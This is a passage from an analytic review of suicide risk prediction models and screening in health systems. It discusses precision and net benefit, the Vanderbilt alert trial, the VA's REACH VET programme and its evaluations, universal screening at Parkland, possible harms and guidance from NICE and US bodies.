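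Researchers can avoid this by using death certificates for the outcome, or by counting only a patient's first coded attempt, as the Pittsburgh and Boston teams did. But the first coded attempt is not always the first attempt. In Bayramli and colleagues' data, notes mentioned suicide attempts for about 15% of the people with a "first" attempt and about 2% of everyone else. Some of these mentions may be denials, but others probably describe attempts that nobody coded.

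A study that analyses visits can also count the same suicide more than once. If a patient has two appointments in the three months before a suicide, the study records two correct predictions for one death.

Other factors make models look worse than they are. Matching on an existing risk score removes everything the score already captures. Leaving out notes from the final days prevents a model from learning from records written after the death, but it may also remove real warnings. Measuring later attempts by codes misses the uncoded ones, which lowers precision. If clinicians already treat high-risk patients effectively, fewer of them will die and the model's precision will fall.

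### The dispute over low precision

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are not accurate enough to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. With a recall of 45%, the models would put more than half of the people who later die by suicide in the low-risk group, which could falsely reassure clinicians. Most people in the high-risk group would receive an intervention they may not need. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering effective aftercare without sorting people by risk. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) also consider AI not accurate enough, along with clinical judgment and psychological theories.

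Defenders of the models emphasise how much of the risk falls in a small group. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides in the following 90 days. Of the patients in that group, 5.4% attempted suicide and 0.26%, or about one in 385, died by suicide. That death rate is low, but it is nearly ten times the average for all visits.

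If a follow-up programme prevented a fifth of suicides, staff would need to reach about 1,900 people in the top 5% to prevent one death, compared with roughly 18,500 people chosen at random. If it also prevented a fifth of attempts, it would prevent one attempt for every 93 people reached in the top group.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues write that services with limited staff have to set priorities and currently rely on clinicians' subjective judgment to do so. Research cited by Bayramli and colleagues found that clinicians' intuition was no better than chance.

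*Suicide prediction models* (2019) takes a position in between. It says that current tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good, but that net benefit is a better test than precision. Net benefit weighs correct flags against wrong ones according to how much harm a wrong flag does:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of wrong flags, and N is the number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk at which the intervention would be worth offering, so it is low for a harmless intervention.

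If the results above held for 100,000 patients, about 27 would die within 90 days, and 13 of them would be among the 5,000 people in the top 5%.

- For a phone call, a clinician might accept 999 unnecessary calls to reach one person who would otherwise die, so t is 0.1%. Calling the top 5% gives a net benefit of about 8 per 100,000, while calling everyone gives −73.
- For a hospital admission, t might be 5%. Admitting the top 5% gives a net benefit of about −250.

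The same score is therefore useful for deciding whom to phone but harmful as a reason for admission. Critics are right that a precision of 0.26% can't justify any step that would seriously burden a patient who was never going to die by suicide. They also point out that most deaths happen outside the flagged group. That is a reason not to withdraw care from everyone else, but a hospital can offer flagged patients extra help without doing so. Spittal and colleagues themselves cite a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective at a specificity of 95% if recall was at least 17%, and they found a recall of 45%.

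The calculation for the phone call counts every correct flag as a benefit, but reaching a person helps only if the call lowers their risk. *Suicide prediction models* warns that nobody can fairly assess the value of better tools until there is evidence about which preventive interventions work.

Spittal and colleagues suggest using AI instead to identify each patient's modifiable risk factors. These are much more common than suicide, so precision would be easier to achieve. Current suicidal thoughts that a clinician wrote down but nobody coded would be a natural target, because a clinician can ask the patient about them and offer treatment without predicting suicide.

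## What happens after a flag

A flag can help a patient only after someone reads it, decides whether it is right and talks to the patient. Researchers have published little about these steps for systems that analyze notes. Most of the evidence comes from risk models that use structured data to predict a future attempt or death. It shows how clinicians respond to a flag, but not what analyzing notes would add.

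Two tools that search clinical notes have come closer to clinical use. The Department of Veterans Affairs has software that looks for signs of suicidal ideation in the notes of veterans receiving specialist care for post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The article reports no results for the software. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* describes a model for psychiatric inpatients that searches clinicians' daily reports for suicidal incidents nobody had formally reported. Its developers called the results exploratory and planned to retrain the model before a pilot.

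### The cost of checking charts

Before anyone calls a patient about an uncoded suicide attempt, someone should check that the record describes one. The reviewers in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* needed between 25 minutes and two hours per chart. At that rate, checking 1,000 flags would take one reader:

- 1,000 × 25 minutes = about 420 hours at the low end
- 1,000 × 2 hours = 2,000 hours at the high end

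The high figure is more than a year of full-time work. If half of the flags are correct, as they were for the veterans who scored 0.5 or more, reviewers would spend between 50 minutes and four hours reading for each history they confirm.

Even a mediocre ranking of charts saves a lot of work compared with reading them at random. About 6% of uncoded veterans have documented self-harm, so a reader choosing charts at random would open about 16 to find one case, which would take seven to 32 hours.

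Flags from a system that reads notes should be quicker to check than flags from an algorithm that uses only codes, because the system can show the reviewer the sentence that triggered the flag. At the pace of the annotators who read Melbourne's short triage notes, judging 1,000 flagged passages would take about 20 hours instead of 420 to 2,000. But a reviewer who reads only the flagged passage can miss a correction elsewhere in the record, so doubtful flags would still need a full reading.

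### An alert during the visit

A hospital can also skip the chart check and send the flag straight to the clinician who is about to see the patient. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, the model behind the alerts used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data, but no notes, to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days.

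Between August 2022 and February 2023, the model scored 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) at or above the 2% threshold. The record system randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. One alert opened a window on the clinician's screen and showed an icon in the patient's summary panel. The other showed only the icon, and the clinician had to hover over it to see the same message. With either alert, the clinician could open a standard suicide risk questionnaire, choose another form of assessment or do nothing.

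| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Suicidal ideation or attempt recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The pop-up clearly got more clinicians to act. But for 58 of the 121 decisions to assess, the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked and not written it down, and others may have clicked the button and then run out of time.

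Notes from the same clinics a year earlier documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits, so the icon alone did no better than no alert, and possibly worse. The system randomised visits rather than clinicians, so many clinicians probably saw both versions and may have learned to wait for the pop-up.

The trial was too small to show an effect on attempts or deaths. Both arms also had an alert, so even a much larger trial would only have compared two kinds of alert.

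The model probably overestimated risk in these clinics by a wide margin. Its average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but none were recorded. Even allowing for chance, that suggests a true rate of no more than about 0.5%. The assessments can't explain the gap, because clinicians decided to assess only 4% of the patients in the icon arm. Some attempts may be missing from the records because the patients were treated elsewhere or not at all.

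### REACH VET: calling the patient between visits

The VHA's REACH VET programme doesn't wait for an appointment. Each month since 2017, its model has scored every patient who had VHA care in the previous two years and flagged the 0.1% with the highest predicted suicide risk at each facility. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, describe what follows:

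1. A coordinator at the facility sees the veteran's name on a dashboard and works out which clinician knows the veteran best.
2. That clinician reviews the veteran's treatment and considers what to add.
3. The clinician contacts the veteran. They may write a safety plan together, which sets out what the veteran can do and whom to call in a crisis, or agree on closer monitoring or help with coping.
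4. Both staff members record what they did in a standard note.

The calls have no script. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the clinician typically says the veteran has been identified as at elevated risk, offers resources and asks what would help.

*Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that the programme flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, or 48 for each of the 141 facilities. Most of these names must repeat from month to month, because the programme had flagged only about 130,000 different veterans by late 2025, or roughly nine new people per facility per month. The list is manageable, though some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

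Staff took time to adopt the programme. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans and reached about three quarters of those, or roughly a third of everyone flagged. By September 2021, they tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of those, according to McCarthy's slides in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* reports that providers had contacted 98% by October 2020, but that figure probably includes unsuccessful attempts.

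### Did the programme help?

Comparing veterans before and after a flag would tend to overstate the programme's effect. The model selects people partly because of a recent suicide attempt or hospital stay, so they would usually do better over the next six months even if nobody called. McCarthy and colleagues therefore took the change among flagged veterans after the flag date, subtracted the change among veterans just below the threshold (the next 0.2%), and then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

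The share of top-tier veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points during the programme, compared with 4 points in the tier below. Before the programme, it had fallen by 7 and 3 points:

effect = (10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 percentage points fewer

Most of the 10-point fall would thus have happened anyway. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimated effect to 5 points, the figure usually quoted. It is surprising that adjusting for two such basic characteristics more than doubled the estimate, so the true effect may be closer to 2 points. The comparison also assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The team tested this and found small differences in earlier trends for most outcomes, including suicide attempts.

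Flagged veterans also completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan, the share who got one within six months rose from 12.8% before the programme to 16.8%. The share barely changed among veterans in the next lower risk tier.

The programme has not shown an effect on deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to two years and included veterans flagged up to June 2021. It used a hazard ratio, in which 1 means no effect and a lower number means fewer suicides than expected.

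| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

Dent and colleagues stress that suicide is too rare for them to detect a small benefit in their data. They would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference at 12 months. But a large benefit in the first year looks unlikely, because the 12-month interval includes a reduction of 6% at most. At two years, a reduction of up to about a third remains possible.

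Even a very effective programme could not change the national total much while it covers so few people. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped build the model, told Government Executive that the top 0.1% account for 2% to 3% of suicides in the VA. There were 2,429 suicides among VA patients in 2021, so about 50 to 70 a year would be in the flagged group. Preventing a fifth of these would save 10 to 15 lives, which is well worth doing but would be hard to detect in the statistics. Kessler thinks a model applied to recently hospitalised patients would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money.

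### The 2025 revision

The VA began using a new version of the model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. A 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, had found that the original gave extra weight to being a divorced or widowed man but to no comparable group of women. The original model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Version 2.0 includes both and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

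The revised model, version 2.0, also uses far more variables, 650 compared with 61 in the original. Kessler had cut the original's variables down from 381 because adding more eventually makes predictions worse. Version 2.0 draws on data from more than 7 million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. Both evaluations of patient outcomes cover the original model, so the new model's effect on attempts and deaths is unknown.

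### Asking every patient

The main alternative to flagging is to screen every patient for suicide risk. Parkland Health, a large public health system in Dallas, began doing so in February 2015. Kimberly Roaten, who leads the programme, explained in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Universal Screening Can Help Identify People at Risk for Suicide* (2022) that people who die by suicide are more likely to have seen a primary care or emergency clinician than a psychiatric one, so screening only psychiatric patients misses many of them.

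Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) summarises a study by Childs and colleagues of 5.2 million Parkland encounters in the five years before and after universal screening began. Staff identified suicide risk at 0.7% of encounters before and 3.5% after. In outpatient clinics, the share rose fortyfold, from 0.04% to 1.6%. The largest relative increases were among older adults, Black patients, people who were divorced, separated or widowed, and people without insurance.

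The number of people found probably rose by less, since the study counted encounters and one patient can have many. Another psychiatric facility in the area also closed in 2018, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland. As with an algorithm, finding more people at risk is not evidence of preventing suicide.

Screening every patient takes a lot of staff time. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that Parkland completes 40,000 to 50,000 screenings a month. If 3.5% of these are positive, staff must assess about 1,600 patients further each month. Childs and colleagues say the cost of this follow-up, especially for patients in no immediate danger, still needs careful study.

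Screening also depends on staff completing it. In *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*, staff did so at 84.8% of visits. In an emergency department of the Indian Health Service, the federal health service for Native Americans, they did so at 62.7%.

### When a flag adds something to a question

That Indian Health Service site provides the clearest comparison of screening questions and model flags. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) compared a model based on structured data with the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a short set of questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The study covered 26,896 emergency visits at which staff had asked the ASQ, and a suicide attempt or death followed 102 of them within 90 days. The shares of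 visits flagged, given below, are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Flag the visit if | Visits flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ is positive | 3% | 18% | 2.2% |
| Model score is in the top 5% | 5% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Either of these | 7% | 48% | 2.7% |
| Both of these | 1% | 13% | 5.0% |
| ASQ is positive or model score is in the top 25% | 26% | 80% | 1.2% |

Flagging the top 5% of model scores as well as positive ASQ screens produces about 1,000 more flags and catches about 31 more of the 102 visits, so roughly one extra flag in 32 is useful. Flagging the top 25% lowers the yield to about one in 100. Requiring both a positive screen and a high model score gives the best precision but misses seven of every eight cases. Goklish and colleagues prefer to use the model as a safety net for patients who answered no or were not asked. None of the patients who died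 by suicide had screened positive in the 90 days before their deaths.

The model had an advantage because its inputs included earlier screening results and documented ideation. Its predictions therefore relied partly on answers patients had already given, which a good record search should use.

Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, followed 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 for up to two and a half years after an emergency visit to a children's hospital. They set their algorithm to flag 8.1% of patients, the same share that the screening questions flagged. Of the 495 patients who later attempted suicide, both methods identified 126, only the algorithm identified 125, and only the questions identified 55. Neither identified the other 189.

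That probably overstates the algorithm's lead, because the algorithm could use diagnosis codes from the screening visit. When a child screens positive, staff are likely to record depression or suicidal thoughts, so some of the algorithm's information may have come from the screening questions. The patients it flagged also had more earlier visits and diagnoses, so it would be less useful for a child with a short record.

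A flag is most useful when the record contains something that the patient's answer to a screening question today does not, such as a "yes" from three years ago or an attempt described in an old admission note. It also helps when nobody has asked the patient about suicide, or when the patient has no upcoming appointment. If the patient is present and willing to talk, their answer is better evidence of current thoughts than anything in the record. Flags and questions can also be used together. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* describes an alert, planned by researchers in Barcelona, that would use records to support universal screening.

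### Possible harms

Clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no study that had measured how many alerts a model would send staff. The Vanderbilt pop-up interrupted only about 4% of visits, and clinicians still chose not to assess the patient more than half the time. Hospitals can cap the number of alerts per week, but they will then miss more cases. A documented history needs fewer alerts than a risk score, because once someone has confirmed an old attempt and added it to the problem list, the software doesn't need to flag it again.

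A wrong flag can do lasting damage if it becomes part of the record. If software misreads "mom attempted suicide" as the patient's own attempt and someone adds it to the problem list, later clinicians may treat the patient differently, and other software may count the entry as confirmation. At 90% precision, 100 of every 1,000 flagged patients would be at risk of this. At the 30% found in the Boston pregnancy study, 700 would be. How often it happens is unknown. One safeguard is to keep a flag out of the permanent record until a clinician has read the passage and, ideally, asked the patient.

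Flags could also lead to coercion. *AI enabled suicide prediction tools* (D'Hotman and Loh, 2020) notes that many people at risk avoid doctors because they fear stigma and forced treatment. If patients learn that a remark to a nurse can trigger a call, some may stop making such remarks. The REACH VET results are mildly reassuring, because psychiatric admissions fell among flagged veterans relative to the comparison groups, though the evaluation does not separate voluntary from involuntary admissions. A rule that a flag may lead to a phone call but not, by itself, to detention would be a stronger protection.

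Patients may be surprised or upset that software searched their notes. The only evidence of how they react is an anecdote from David Shulkin, who led the VHA when work on REACH VET began. He told Government Executive that veterans had asked clinicians, "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" These veterans sound grateful, but Shulkin heard the story second-hand, and veterans who found the call intrusive may have hung up without saying so.

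Researchers have mostly not asked patients' permission. The Vanderbilt trial had a waiver of consent, partly because a consent form about suicide risk might have prompted clinicians to assess the patient. That is a good reason for a six-month trial but a weak one for a permanent service. A hospital could tell all its patients that it searches records for signs of suicide risk and let them object. Clinicians who call patients can also explain what prompted the call, which is easier when the flag is based on a sentence in the notes than when it is calculated from 650 variables.

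Screening questions, like algorithms, miss some groups more often than others. At Parkland, staff identified risk at fewer than 1% of encounters with Spanish-speaking patients even after universal screening began. *Suicide Prevention Among People of Different Races and Ethnicities* found that Black patients at six large health systems were 12% to 20% less likely than others to be screened at psychiatric and addiction visits. Software that searches notes for past answers will have the same gaps.

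Adding a variable to a model helps only if patients disclose that information. One in three women veterans tells a VA clinician about military sexual trauma, while anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three have experienced it. Models also cannot flag people who have no record. Nearly half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received no VHA care or VA benefits. Hospitals can check accuracy for each group, as the UCLA study of children's visits did, but reaching people outside the system requires other methods.

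The absence of a flag may falsely reassure clinicians. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that the original model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths, so a veteran's absence from its list is almost no evidence of safety. Software can reduce this danger by showing nothing for unflagged patients instead of labelling them "low risk". A future trial should also measure whether clinicians assess unflagged patients less often once flags are in use.

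### Official guidance

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that reviews evidence on preventive care, has not endorsed universal suicide screening. Goklish and colleagues and Aseltine and colleagues report that it found too little evidence to establish a benefit. The Vanderbilt trial's report mistakenly states that the panel recommends suicide screening for adults in primary care, but the 2014 statement it cites also found the evidence insufficient. The panel does recommend screening adults for depression, which often includes the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

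The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to use an evidence-based tool to screen patients at risk of suicide. It does not require universal screening, and most US health systems that screen for suicide risk screen only patients with known mental health conditions.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is stricter about prediction. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells staff not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who is discharged. It also tells them not to sort patients into overall low, medium and high risk, and to assess each person's needs instead. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) object that arguments against prediction models rest largely on classification measures such as recall.

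NICE's advice seems to rule out using a REACH VET score to ration care. It does not rule out software that shows a clinician a suicide attempt already described in the notes, because a recorded attempt is information for the assessment, not a prediction. VHA policy takes the opposite approach to risk scores and requires a clinician to review the care of every flagged veteran and contact them.

This guidance cannot yet draw on a large randomised trial of whether flags from health records reduce suicide attempts. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) plan to test a risk model in the behavioural health clinics of three US health systems (*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*). In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the model but starts at a randomly chosen time, so the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group.
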